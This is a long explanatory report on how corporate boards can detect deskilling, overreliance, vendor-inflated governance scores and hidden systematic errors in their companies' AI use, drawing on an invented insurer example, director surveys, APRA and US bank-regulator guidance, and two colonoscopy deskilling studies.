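# How corporate boards detect deskilling, overreliance and hidden failures in their companies' use of AI

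## What a board can see of its company's AI

A company's shareholders elect its board of directors to oversee management, which consists of the chief executive, the other senior executives and the staff under them. Management runs the company, which includes choosing software, hiring and dismissing staff, setting prices and answering complaints. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the strategy and the largest spending, and has a legal duty to the company to watch over its risks. In most large listed companies, more than half the directors are independent, meaning they hold no other job there.

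Companies now let AI systems draft documents, recommend decisions and sometimes make them. Several things can go wrong without changing any number that directors normally read. Staff can lose the ability to do a task, reviewers can approve wrong outputs because they look right, and one fault can repeat across thousands of customers. Whether a board can detect such problems depends on what it gets to see. Directors serve part-time, meet periodically and "rely heavily on the information presented to them" (Jørgensen, 2026, *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*). Boards commonly meet quarterly, with extra meetings for a takeover or a crisis, so a system that goes wrong the week after a meeting can run for nearly three months before the directors meet again.

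### How information reaches directors

Most of what a board sees of its company's AI comes from management. Executives send directors a pack of papers before each meeting and present from it at the meeting. Small committees of directors do the detailed work. An audit committee looks at the accounts and internal controls, and some boards add a risk or technology committee.

A company's risk and compliance staff set limits on what business units may do and check that they follow the law. These staff usually report to an executive. Internal auditors, who are also employees, test whether the controls work, and they can normally report directly to the audit committee without going through the managers whose work they examine. *Independent assurance* is checking by people who didn't build or buy a system and don't run it. Outside auditors can provide it too.

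A board can't read everything, so someone has to decide what reaches it. *The AI reckoning* (Baig, Dave and colleagues, 2025), an article by McKinsey consultants, suggests that the full board discuss large AI investments, committees handle risk frameworks and important supplier reviews, and management keep routine operating decisions. It also suggests that companies set *escalation triggers* in advance. These are thresholds that, when crossed, require a report to senior management or the board.

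Boards hear about AI mostly from the people responsible for the technology. For *Governance of AI*, Deloitte surveyed 695 directors and executives in 56 countries in January and February 2025 and asked whom in management their boards mainly dealt with on AI. The most common answers were the chief information or technology officer (72%) and the chief executive (52%). Only 12% named the chief risk officer, 5% the head of human resources and 4% the chief operating officer. The low figures for the last two are awkward because the head of human resources is the executive most likely to know whether staff still have their skills, and the chief operating officer is closest to the daily work in which reviewers approve or reject what a system produces.

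In a PwC survey of over 500 executives, 32% said management could make boards more effective by being more open about key risks or internal challenges. Only 10% thought that a lack of access to the right information hampered board decisions. The Society for Corporate Governance's *C-Suite Weighs in on Board Effectiveness* (2026) summarises the survey.

What does get through tends to arrive after something has happened. A post on the blog of ECGI, the European Corporate Governance Institute, describes a survey of 263 directors in Latin America and the Caribbean, for whom AI most often came up through cybersecurity incidents, regulatory compliance or risk reviews. Slow changes in how people work set off none of these. van Orton (2026), in *Invisible work, visible risk*, makes the same complaint from the chair of a board committee on people and culture: AI sits inside workflows and outputs that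 directors rarely see. (Van Orton also sells AI training to boards.)

### An insurer's claims desk

In an invented example, an insurer receives 10,000 household claims a month. It buys a claims-sorting system from a *vendor*, an outside company that supplies an AI model or software that contains AI. The system reads each claim and recommends paying, refusing or investigating it. A human claims handler then confirms or changes the recommendation.

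Suppose 500 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong. The handlers change 200 of the wrong ones and 100 of the right ones, or 300 in all. Two easily confused rates describe this.

- The *override rate* is the share of all AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. Here it is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%.
- The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect. Here it is 200 out of 500, or 40%.

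The software logs every change, so the override rate is easy to include in a board paper. The log isn't enough to calculate the catch rate, because nobody has a list of the 500 errors. The override rate is a poor substitute, since it would also have been 3% if the system had made only 200 errors and the handlers had caught them all but changed 100 correct recommendations as well. To estimate the catch rate, the insurer has to run a *seeded error test*, in which it plants known errors among the recommendations and counts how many the handlers find.

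Handlers show *overreliance* when they accept the system's recommendations more often than its accuracy warrants. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it independently, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A handler might approve a bad refusal because the system recommended it, or overlook a forged receipt because no warning appeared.

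In this example, 300 wrong decisions a month get past the handlers. They may be unrelated mistakes, or some may come from a *systematic failure*, an error that recurs for the same reason across many cases. For example, the system might misread one builder's invoice layout as a sign of earlier damage and refuse every claim that contains it. A systematic failure can also appear in a system that worked well at launch. *Drift* is a change in accuracy after deployment because the data, the world or the model has changed, for example when a new type of roof comes into fashion or the vendor updates the model.

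After three years of confirming the AI's recommendations, the handlers may no longer be able to judge a difficult claim alone. *Deskilling* is losing the ability to do a task without AI after a period of doing it with AI. The direct way to look for it is to measure *unaided performance*, how well people do the task with the AI switched off. Even without measuring this, the insurer would find out on the day it lost the system and had to use its *fallback*, the way it would carry on without the AI.

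Finally, *governance maturity* is the extent to which a company's AI policies, controls and expertise exist and work in practice. Companies often score their own maturity. An insurer can give itself a good score for having a written AI policy, a signed vendor contract and a committee without having tested whether they work.

### Four risks, and how one feeds another

A 2026 article by Nasdaq Governance Solutions, which sells software to boards, lists four risks in corporate AI use: AI governance can look stronger than it is because the company relies on its vendors, people can lose skills, plausible outputs can hide systematic errors, and decisions can come faster than anyone can review them. The list is useful because all four risks can grow while ordinary board papers stay reassuring. But it is a practitioner's checklist, not a research finding. The article gives no reason to think these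 are the most common or most damaging ways for corporate AI to go wrong, and someone worried about data theft would list different risks.

These problems also make one another worse, as the insurer's case shows. Before the system arrived, a handler spent twelve minutes on each claim and decided 40 in an eight-hour day, so the insurer needed about thirteen handlers. Because the vendor's contract came with an accuracy report, management saw no reason to pay people to redo the vendor's checks and did not replace experienced handlers who left. A handler who only confirms recommendations spends three minutes on each claim and can clear 160 a day, so four people now cover the month's work. The newer ones have never assessed a claim from scratch.

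If the catch rate drops from 40% to 20% as a result, and the system still makes 500 errors a month, the handlers will find 100 of them instead of 200. The number of wrong decisions that reach customers will rise from 300 to 400. But in a board paper that counts only the errors found, errors would appear to have halved. Management could fairly cite that drop as evidence that the vendor's report was right, and the next staff cut would be easier to approve.

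A company needs skilled reviewers to notice hidden failures, but vendor assurances remove its reason to keep them, and speed leaves them no time to look. If the system got five claims wrong a month instead of 500, missing most of them would do little damage, and the insurer would be right to employ fewer handlers. But the board can't tell from its papers whether the number is closer to five or 500.

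Advisers to boards have begun to describe parts of this chain. In *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, a memorandum from the accounting and consulting firm EY, Henderson and Smith imagine a director reviewing a plan to cut over a third of the junior workforce because AI can do its work. They warn of "workslop", polished AI-assisted work that is inaccurate or empty, and of the loss of the junior jobs in which people learn to recognise it. Just over half of the 19 heads of investor stewardship whom EY interviewed worried that companies would lose expertise in the longer term as on-the-job learning declined. The interviews show that some large investors are concerned, but not that this loss is already happening.

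### How ready boards are

Nearly every figure on board readiness comes from an organisation that benefits from a finding that boards are unprepared. Deloitte, EY, McKinsey, PwC and the consultancy Protiviti all advise companies on AI, and the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), the American directors' association, offers courses on overseeing it. Most of the surveys also rely on directors' self-reports. The figures are still useful if the reader knows who was surveyed and what they were asked.

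AI has moved quickly up boards' agendas. Sikora (2026), in *NACD Quarterly Survey*, reports that 65% of 132 directors of US public companies surveyed in June 2026 put AI among their boards' top issues for the coming quarter, up from 27% in early 2025. Fewer boards discuss it regularly. Deloitte's global survey found AI on the agenda of every meeting at 17% of boards and absent from the agenda at 31%. About a year later, Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* reported on a survey of 772 directors and executives worldwide. Protiviti emphasises that 63% of organisations reporting high returns on AI discuss it at every board meeting, against 13% of those reporting low returns. But companies whose AI projects go well have good reason to discuss them, so the link doesn't show that board attention produces the returns.

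Company secretaries and in-house lawyers, who draw up the board agendas, describe less regular discussion of AI. In Deloitte's *Artificial intelligence (AI) revisited* (2025), 70% of the large companies that answered discussed AI ad hoc or as needed, and none discussed it at every regular meeting. Only 56 people answered the question, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Boards that spend more time on AI don't necessarily spend it on deskilling or overreliance. Sikora ties the 2026 surge largely to cybersecurity, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model adept at finding security flaws in software. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) asked roughly 600 directors of US public companies to choose up to three AI risks that most concerned them as overseers. Cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property was chosen by 69%, and heavy investment without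 clear returns by 44%. A sizeable minority, 35%, chose "overreliance on AI outputs leading to weakened human judgment", so directors have at least heard of the problem.

The most quoted figure on directors' knowledge, that 66% of boards have "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI, comes from the same 695 Deloitte respondents, of whom 84% were directors and fewer than half served listed companies. The previous year's figure was 79%. Baig and colleagues repeated the 66% figure, with a footnote to an article by Deloitte's authors and to a McKinsey board survey, and Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* then credited it to McKinsey. The figure in all three places comes from one survey, now almost two years old. Van Orton's article has a similar slip. It says that 45% of boards do not yet have AI on the agenda, but that is Deloitte's 2024 result, which had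 fallen to 31% by the 2025 survey. PwC asked directors a different question in 2026, and 71% named AI among up to three skills that their board needed to strengthen. Yet only 27% called specialised expertise, such as AI or cybersecurity, very important in choosing the next director, while 81% said so of fit with the board's culture.

Estimates of AI expertise on boards vary widely. *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) reports that 35% of the 80 Fortune 100 companies whose filings EY reviewed credited at least one sitting director with AI expertise. The Fortune 100 are the largest American companies by revenue. The Conference Board's *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* puts AI expertise among directors at under 3% across the S&P 500, a broader set of large companies. Axios gives 13% for the S&P 500, citing a report it doesn't name. Company size explains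 some of the gap, and the definition of expertise probably explains more, since companies can describe a director's background as generously as they like. None of these figures shows that a director could question a vendor's accuracy report.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, EY found that 48% of the Fortune 100 companies it reviewed in 2025 disclosed AI as a focus of board oversight, up from 16% a year before. The share assigning AI to a committee rose from one in ten to four in ten. Baig and colleagues cite a McKinsey count in which 39% of the Fortune 100 disclosed any form of board oversight of AI. Because these disclosures are voluntary, a company may have good oversight without reporting it, or report oversight that amounts to only a sentence in a charter.

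For what boards had actually done, the most detailed source is NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), with 146 respondents.

| Step the board had taken on AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Set aside time for discussion by the full board | 62% |
| Asked management how AI could affect workforce needs | 53% |
| Assessed risks associated with AI | 49% |
| Adopted an AI governance framework | 36% |
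| Wrote AI oversight into committee charters | 27% |
| Conducted an audit of where the company uses AI | 23% |
| Established an AI education plan for directors | 18% |
| Established metrics for management's reports | 6% |

The steps that need only a conversation are near the top, and those that would produce evidence are near the bottom. The 6% figure represents nine of 146 respondents. Baig and colleagues report that a higher share, about 15% of boards, receive any AI-related metrics, but their figure comes from NACD's separate survey of private companies. They recommend that boards ask for override rates and the results of backup drills. That would be a start, but an override rate means little on its own, as the insurer's 3% shows.

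Boards pay even less attention to skills. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) found that fewer than half of boards had reviewed how AI and related workforce changes would affect the company's talent and capabilities. NACD wants workforce reports to go beyond headcount and turnover and show where capabilities are weakening. At the insurer, a headcount report would show the drop from thirteen handlers to four as a saving.

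## How vendor reliance overstates governance maturity

The insurer's management relied on the vendor's accuracy report instead of paying for its own checks. The same report raises the insurer's governance maturity score, through several steps that don't require anyone to lie.

### From a vendor's test to a board's score

Suppose the vendor tested its claims-sorting system on past claims from many insurers and found that 98% of the recommendations were right. In the test set, 90% of the claims were simple (a stolen bicycle, a broken window) and 10% were complicated (a leak through three floors). The system got 99% of the simple claims right and 89% of the complicated ones:

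0.90 × 99% + 0.10 × 89% = 98%

The insurer mostly covers older houses, so 40% of its claims are complicated. The same system does worse there:

0.60 × 99% + 0.40 × 89% = 95%

At that rate, 10,000 claims a month produce 500 wrong recommendations, compared with 200 at the vendor's reported rate. The vendor's report is correct, but it covers other insurers' claims.

The vendor's sales staff then condense the test into a summary, with the 98% on the first slide. The split between simple and complicated claims, which the insurer needs to calculate its own figure, goes into an appendix or gets lost.

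The summary often comes with a certificate, which usually covers less than the buyer assumes. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. Certification against it doesn't establish that a particular product sorts claims correctly. American accountants also issue SOC 2 reports on vendors' security and related controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date, and a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period. Either may list controls that the customer has to run for the vendor's controls to be effective, and a buyer that doesn't read the report may not be running them.

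Management now scores the company. For example, a manager might fill in a questionnaire that gives one point for each of six controls, and award the point if a document exists.

| Control | Document that earns the point | What the document leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy testing | Vendor's accuracy report | Accuracy on the insurer's own claims |
| AI risk management | Vendor's certificate | Whether the claims product works |
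| Monitoring | Vendor's description of its dashboard | Whether anyone at the insurer acts on an alert |
| Human review | Policy that a handler confirms every recommendation | How many errors the handlers catch |
| Inventory of AI systems | Procurement's list | Tools that nobody bought through procurement |
| Exit from the vendor | Plan in the contract file | Whether anyone could carry it out |

The insurer scores six out of six, and the vendor wrote the papers behind three of the points. The board sees the six.

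Self-scoring has other weaknesses even without a vendor. The people who fill in the questionnaire often run the controls, so a low score reflects badly on their own work. Testing whether a control works takes longer than checking documents and sometimes annoys a business unit. If the company averages its scores, a high score for an excellent policy can offset a low one for an untested exit plan. A year-on-year rise may only mean that someone has written more policies.

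### What APRA found at large Australian companies

Some of the most direct evidence that boards rely on vendors' material comes from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA). It supervises banks, insurers and most of the superannuation (pension) industry, which hold A$9.8 trillion for their customers. In late 2025 its staff examined how a selected group of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees used and governed AI. APRA (2026) reported the results on 30 April in a letter to every company it regulates. Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, describe it as APRA's first published set of AI-specific expectations of boards.

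Every company in the review was adopting AI. Many were trying or introducing it in software engineering, loan processing, fraud detection, customer service and claims triage, which the invented insurer's system also does. APRA found that boards were keen on the benefits, but many directors were still gaining the technical knowledge they needed to challenge management on the risks. It also noted "an overreliance on vendor presentations and summaries" and found that boards had not looked hard enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour, or at how a failure would affect critical operations.

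Some companies depended heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI. Few had shown robust contingency plans or tested how they would leave or replace a critical provider. Contracts had often fallen behind how the companies were using the products. APRA saw little evidence of clauses on audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes in how the vendor handles data.

Vendors have their own suppliers. For example, a company may buy claims software from a vendor that rents a language model from a third company, which trained the model on data from elsewhere. APRA found that these upstream links can be opaque, which makes it harder for a buyer to judge the product's performance, bias, resilience and security for itself.

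APRA criticised companies for relying on sample-based checks and on point-in-time checks, such as a test before launch or a yearly certificate. If the vendor changes the model in June, a certificate from January applies to the old version. Few companies monitored their models continuously for drift, bias or broken controls, and many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI.

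APRA also found a gap between documents and practice that was unrelated to vendors. Most companies accepted that its existing standards covered AI, but few had put working governance in place. Staff were using AI tools outside the approved controls, and in many cases the company relied mainly on a policy against this or on detecting it afterwards, even though it could have blocked the tools. A manager who assessed governance by scoring documents would still count that policy in the company's favour.

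APRA doesn't say in its letter how many companies it examined, or how many it means by "some" and "few". It chose large companies, and supervisors look for weaknesses, so the findings don't show how common these problems are among companies in general. The letter is good evidence for each problem separately (boards relying on vendors' summaries, policies without working controls, exits that nobody had tested). But APRA doesn't say that the companies had scored themselves highly. I am inferring that the problems together inflate maturity scores, though I think most people who have filled in a maturity questionnaire would find that an easy inference.

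APRA told boards to understand AI well enough to challenge management. It also told them to oversee an AI strategy that includes monitoring of outside suppliers and triggers defined in advance for when a system isn't working as expected. It expects companies to have an inventory of AI tools and uses, a map of the whole supply chain, contracts that let them see how a model behaves and when it changes, and credible ways to replace a critical provider. It proposed no new rules for now, but said it would consider enforcement against companies that manage these risks badly.

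In November, APRA's John Lonsdale said that two of the regulator's three AI concerns had escalated (Wood, 2026, *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*). APRA's 2027 stress test will be its first to model AI-driven disruption (Recamara, 2026, *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks*).

### What American bank regulators ask for

American bank regulators have dealt with models bought from vendors for much longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

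Under SR 26-2, a bank that buys a model should still have it validated, by its own staff or by outsiders.

- The bank learns how the model works, including its design, the data behind it and its performance.
- It keeps monitoring the model after launch and compares the outputs with what really happened, to see whether the model is still accurate and fit for its purpose.
- If the vendor has customised the model, the bank documents, justifies and evaluates the changes.

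The agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret. They say the principles apply anyway.

The older text was stricter. Under the version the FDIC (2024) publishes, banks should require vendors to provide design evidence, test results and a clear account of the product's limitations. They should also check whether the vendor's development data resemble their own situation, and track the model's performance "using the bank's own outcomes". At the invented insurer, either step would have revealed the difference between 98% and 95%. The table draws on the two texts and on the comparison in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

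| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | No size threshold from the Federal Reserve or OCC | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Evidence from the vendor | Bank should require design evidence, test results and limitations | Bank should develop an understanding of the model |
| Loss of the vendor | Bank should have a contingency plan | No explicit mention of a plan |
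| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| The board | Board or its delegates approve the policies and review them yearly | No specific duty |
| Generative and agentic AI | Older than the technology | Excluded |

SR 11-7 was never formally binding, but its references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it. The agencies say in SR 26-2 that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

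The exclusion of generative and agentic AI, in the last row, matters most for a board that is buying AI today. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and agentic AI carries out tasks in several steps with some independence. The agencies excluded both in a footnote because they are new and changing fast. SR 26-2 therefore covers a statistical model that predicts loan defaults but not a chatbot that answers borrowers' questions. Under the footnote, the bank decides what controls such tools need as part of its general risk management. A director who hears that "our AI complies with SR 26-2" should ask which systems that statement covers.

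The OCC (2026) has since filled part of the gap for its own examiners by publishing a framework in November for examining banks' use of AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, and vendor risk is one of its sixteen components. But it sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, and its suggestions are mostly things a bank "may" do.

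Bank examiners now ask about vendor risk and kill switches in routine examinations, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own set of AI questions and document requests, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

None of this binds an insurer or a retailer, but SR 11-7 is still a useful list of what a careful buyer asks for. APRA found companies weakest in the parts that the agencies dropped, such as the contingency plan.

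### Tests a board can ask for

Directors can test a control by picking a date, say 9 March, and asking management to show what the control did that day. For monitoring, they would ask which version of the model was running, what alerts it set off, who read them and what that person did. If nobody can say which version was running, that is already a sign of weak monitoring. The directors or an internal auditor should choose the date, because management is likely to choose a day when the control worked well.

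If a control, such as an emergency off switch, has never been needed, the company has to trigger it on purpose and record the time, the people involved and the result. Under this rule, the insurer's score falls from six to one because it has no dated evidence for five of its controls. The remaining point rests on a software log, which shows only that a handler clicked to confirm every recommendation on 9 March.

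The insurer runs its own test of the system on 400 of its recent claims, drawn at random. Experienced handlers decide each one without seeing the system's recommendation, and a second handler settles the doubtful cases. At twelve minutes a claim, the first round takes 80 hours, or two weeks' work for one person.

If the system disagrees with the handlers' final answer on 20 of the 400 claims, its error rate is 5%. Chance could shift that result by about two percentage points either way, so the vendor's 2% still looks too low for this insurer. If 18 of the 20 errors are among the 160 complicated claims, the insurer also knows to keep its best handlers on complicated claims.

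The insurer can reuse the 400 claims whenever the vendor updates the model, because it already has the answers and only needs to run the new version. It should replace some of the claims every few months so that the set reflects what customers are sending in. It should also keep the set from the vendor, who might otherwise tune the product to it. APRA's complaint about sample-based checks applies to this test too if the insurer runs it once and files the result.

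**Contract rights the company can use**

An audit right lets the buyer, or someone it appoints, inspect the vendor's testing and controls. A change-notice clause requires the vendor to warn the buyer before changing the model. Thirty days' notice would give the insurer time to rerun its 400 claims, and a right to stay on the old version would let it act on a bad result. If the vendor rents its model from another company, it can only pass on the warnings it gets, so the buyer should ask what notice the vendor receives.

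A small buyer may be unable to negotiate such terms with a very large vendor. It can still test the outputs, which doesn't require access to the vendor's code, and it can prefer products that let customers choose when to update. A board can usefully ask when the company last used these rights, because an audit right that nobody has exercised in four years does not show that anyone is checking the vendor.

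**A rehearsed exit from the main provider.** Without the system, the insurer's four handlers could each decide 40 claims a day. In a month of 20 working days, they would decide 3,200 of 10,000 claims, so the backlog would grow by 6,800 a month. This assumes all four can still work unaided at the old speed.

The line "staff will revert to manual processing" in a contract file leaves out all of this, but a rehearsal would expose it within a day. The insurer could switch the system off for one team, on a date when delays would do little harm, and count how many claims the team finishes. Moving to another vendor needs a separate rehearsal, in which staff export the data, set up the replacement, run the 400 claims through it and time each step. They should also check whether both products use the same underlying model, because an outage or a fault in that model could disable both.

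Talking through an exit is cheaper than testing one and catches some problems, such as a missing phone number or a contract that lets the vendor keep the data. But it won't reveal that the team can finish only a third of the work. Australian regulators have moved towards asking for practical proof. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI* describes a later paper in which APRA and ASIC, the country's securities regulator, ask whether companies can keep critical operations going and recover when incidents unfold faster. The law firm takes this to mean that boards now need evidence of implementation, where awareness used to be enough.

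### How many AI systems are missing from the list

A company can run these tests only on systems it knows about. APRA expects companies to keep an inventory of their AI systems, and the American agencies describe doing so as common industry practice, yet few boards in NACD's 2025 survey had checked where their company uses AI. An inventory can miss AI features that a vendor adds to software the company bought years ago, or AI tools that an employee uses through a free account.

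Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose procurement lists 60 AI systems, and the IT department finds 50 by searching its network logs for traffic to AI services. Thirty systems are on both lists.

| | In the network logs | Not in the network logs |
|---|---|---|
| On procurement's list | 30 | 30 |
| Not on procurement's list | 20 | Unknown |

The logs picked up 30 of procurement's 60 systems, or half. If they pick up half of all the systems in the company, then the 50 they found are half the total, and the total is 100. In one step:

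60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different systems, so about 20 are on neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

The estimate depends on the two lists being independent, which means that a system on procurement's list is as likely as any other to appear in the logs. This is often false, because IT staff may have searched the logs for the names of products the company had bought, and so found those products more reliably than others. The overlap is then too large, and the estimate is too low.

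The error can be large. If the logs catch half of the purchased systems but only a quarter of the rest, the 20 unpurchased systems in the logs are a quarter of 80. The total would then be 60 + 80 = 140, so 60 systems would be on neither list instead of 20. The counts of 60, 50 and 30 would be the same in both cases.

The estimate can also be too high. Free tools that staff open in a browser may show up in the logs more readily than AI built into purchased software, which makes the overlap too small. Sloppy matching has the same effect: if five products appear under different names on the two lists, staff will count an overlap of 25, and the estimate rises to 120. Even with perfect independence and matching, chance would leave a range of roughly 85 to 115 for numbers this small.

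A third source, such as expense claims or a staff survey, helps to check whether the first two are independent. It may also identify some of the missing systems, whereas the formula gives only their number. The board can ask how many systems are on each list and how many are on both. A company that can't answer has only ever made one list, as the insurer had when it gave itself a point for its inventory.

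### What vendors do better, and what stays with the buyer

There is a good case for relying on vendors. A vendor can employ specialists that a small company couldn't afford, and it sees failures at all its customers. It can also find rare faults. If one claim in 5,000 triggers a particular error, a vendor that tests 100,000 claims from many insurers should see it about 20 times. The insurer would most likely miss it in its 400 claims, even though the error would affect about two customers a month at 10,000 claims a month. Neither APRA nor the American agencies measured whether vendors test better than their customers, but they very likely do when the customer is small.

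A small insurer that threw out the vendor's report and trusted only its own 400 claims would therefore be worse off. SR 11-7 told banks to expect vendors to test their products, monitor them and share the results. The problem arises when an insurer lets the vendor's work replace checks the vendor can't make. The vendor doesn't know the insurer's mix of claims unless the insurer supplies it. It can't see how carefully the handlers read the product's recommendations, what other AI tools the staff use, or whether the claims desk could manage without the product. It also has a commercial reason not to dwell on how a customer might leave.

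The buyer also remains responsible. In September 2026 US banking regulators proposed looser guidance on managing outside suppliers, but Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that banks would remain liable for what their providers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The proposal isn't final, and the regulators have extended the comment period to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026).

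Small companies can share some of the cost. Several insurers that use the same product could pay one auditor to inspect the vendor and jointly press for notice of model changes. Each insurer would still have to run its own claims through the system, because a shared audit, like the vendor's 98% figure, would not show how the system performs on that insurer's claims.

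## Whether AI use erodes professional skill

The insurer's exit plan works only if four handlers can still assess claims alone at their old speed, and nobody has checked. Researchers have begun to measure how AI use affects skill, mostly among doctors, students and programmers. So far they have better evidence about people failing to learn new skills than about experienced staff losing skills they had.

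### Three reasons for doing worse without AI

Suppose the insurer switches its system off for a day, and the handlers make more mistakes than handlers did before the system arrived.

Experienced professionals who use AI may have lost a skill. *Ontological deskilling* (2026) summarises the usual account for medicine, in which people who hand a task to a machine get less repetition and correction and slowly become worse at it.

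The newer handlers may never have gained the skill. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026) calls this "never-skilling". Trainee doctors who get a diagnosis from AI don't work it out themselves, so they may not build the mental models they will need later. A refresher course would do little for people who never learned the skill.

Or the handlers may still have the skill but be trying less hard. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two causes. People get used to having answers in seconds, so working without AI feels harder than before. And people who rarely work without it don't find out how much they can do, so they give up sooner.

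Reduced effort, a lost skill and a skill never learned would all lower the same test score, but they need different remedies. Effort might return within days once people know that they will get no help. People who have lost a skill need practice, while those who never learned it need training from the beginning by someone who still has it.

It also matters what the score is compared with. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect of AI on skill, λ, as the difference between how well people decide unaided after a period with AI and how well the same people would have decided if they had never had it. A negative λ means deskilling. For example, a new handler gets 70% of claims right unaided in the first week and 75% after a year with the system. That looks like progress. But if the handler would have reached 85% in a year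 of ordinary work, then

λ = 75 − 85 = −10 percentage points

Researchers can't observe the same person over the same year both with and without AI, so they need a comparison group, ideally one chosen at random. The best-known study of skill loss didn't have a comparison group.

### Two colonoscopy studies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine and looks for polyps, small growths on its lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the procedure. Colonoscopy suits research on skill because clinics can count how often each doctor finds adenomas, and doctors who find them more often prevent more cancers.

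*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the study could compare unaided procedures from the three months before its arrival with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided procedures before the AI arrived (226 of 795) and in 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

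Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Six of the doctors had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures in the first phase, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the third. For the less experienced, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. In neither group did the last phase differ significantly from the first. (Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo is an author of both studies.)

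| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Procedures | 1,443, all unaided | 5,013, including 1,739 with AI |
| When the doctors worked unaided | Before AI, then on AI-free days while they still used it on others | Before AI, then after its removal |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which the doctor sized by eye |
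| Unaided result | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |
| What else changed | Clinics nearly doubled their procedures | Up to two years passed, and the mix of patients shifted |

### Why the two results differ

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology,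 Zhou (2025) considers this gap important.

The patients also changed. Men made up 38% of the first group and 45% of the second, which should have raised the detection rate, because doctors find more adenomas in men. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, their estimate hardly changed. But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and people from a waiting list may differ in other ways. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures that used AI, compared with 28.4% of procedures before they had AI. This difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

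The biggest falls also came at the centres that had started highest. One centre fell 12 percentage points from 39.7%. These falls may reflect regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary results to follow unusually good ones whatever happens in between. The Polish team raises this possibility.

The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main measure. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the fact that this drop wasn't statistically significant as a reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. That objection is weaker than it looks, because the count varies a lot from patient to patient, which makes a drop of this size harder to tell from chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at 0.06 per procedure.

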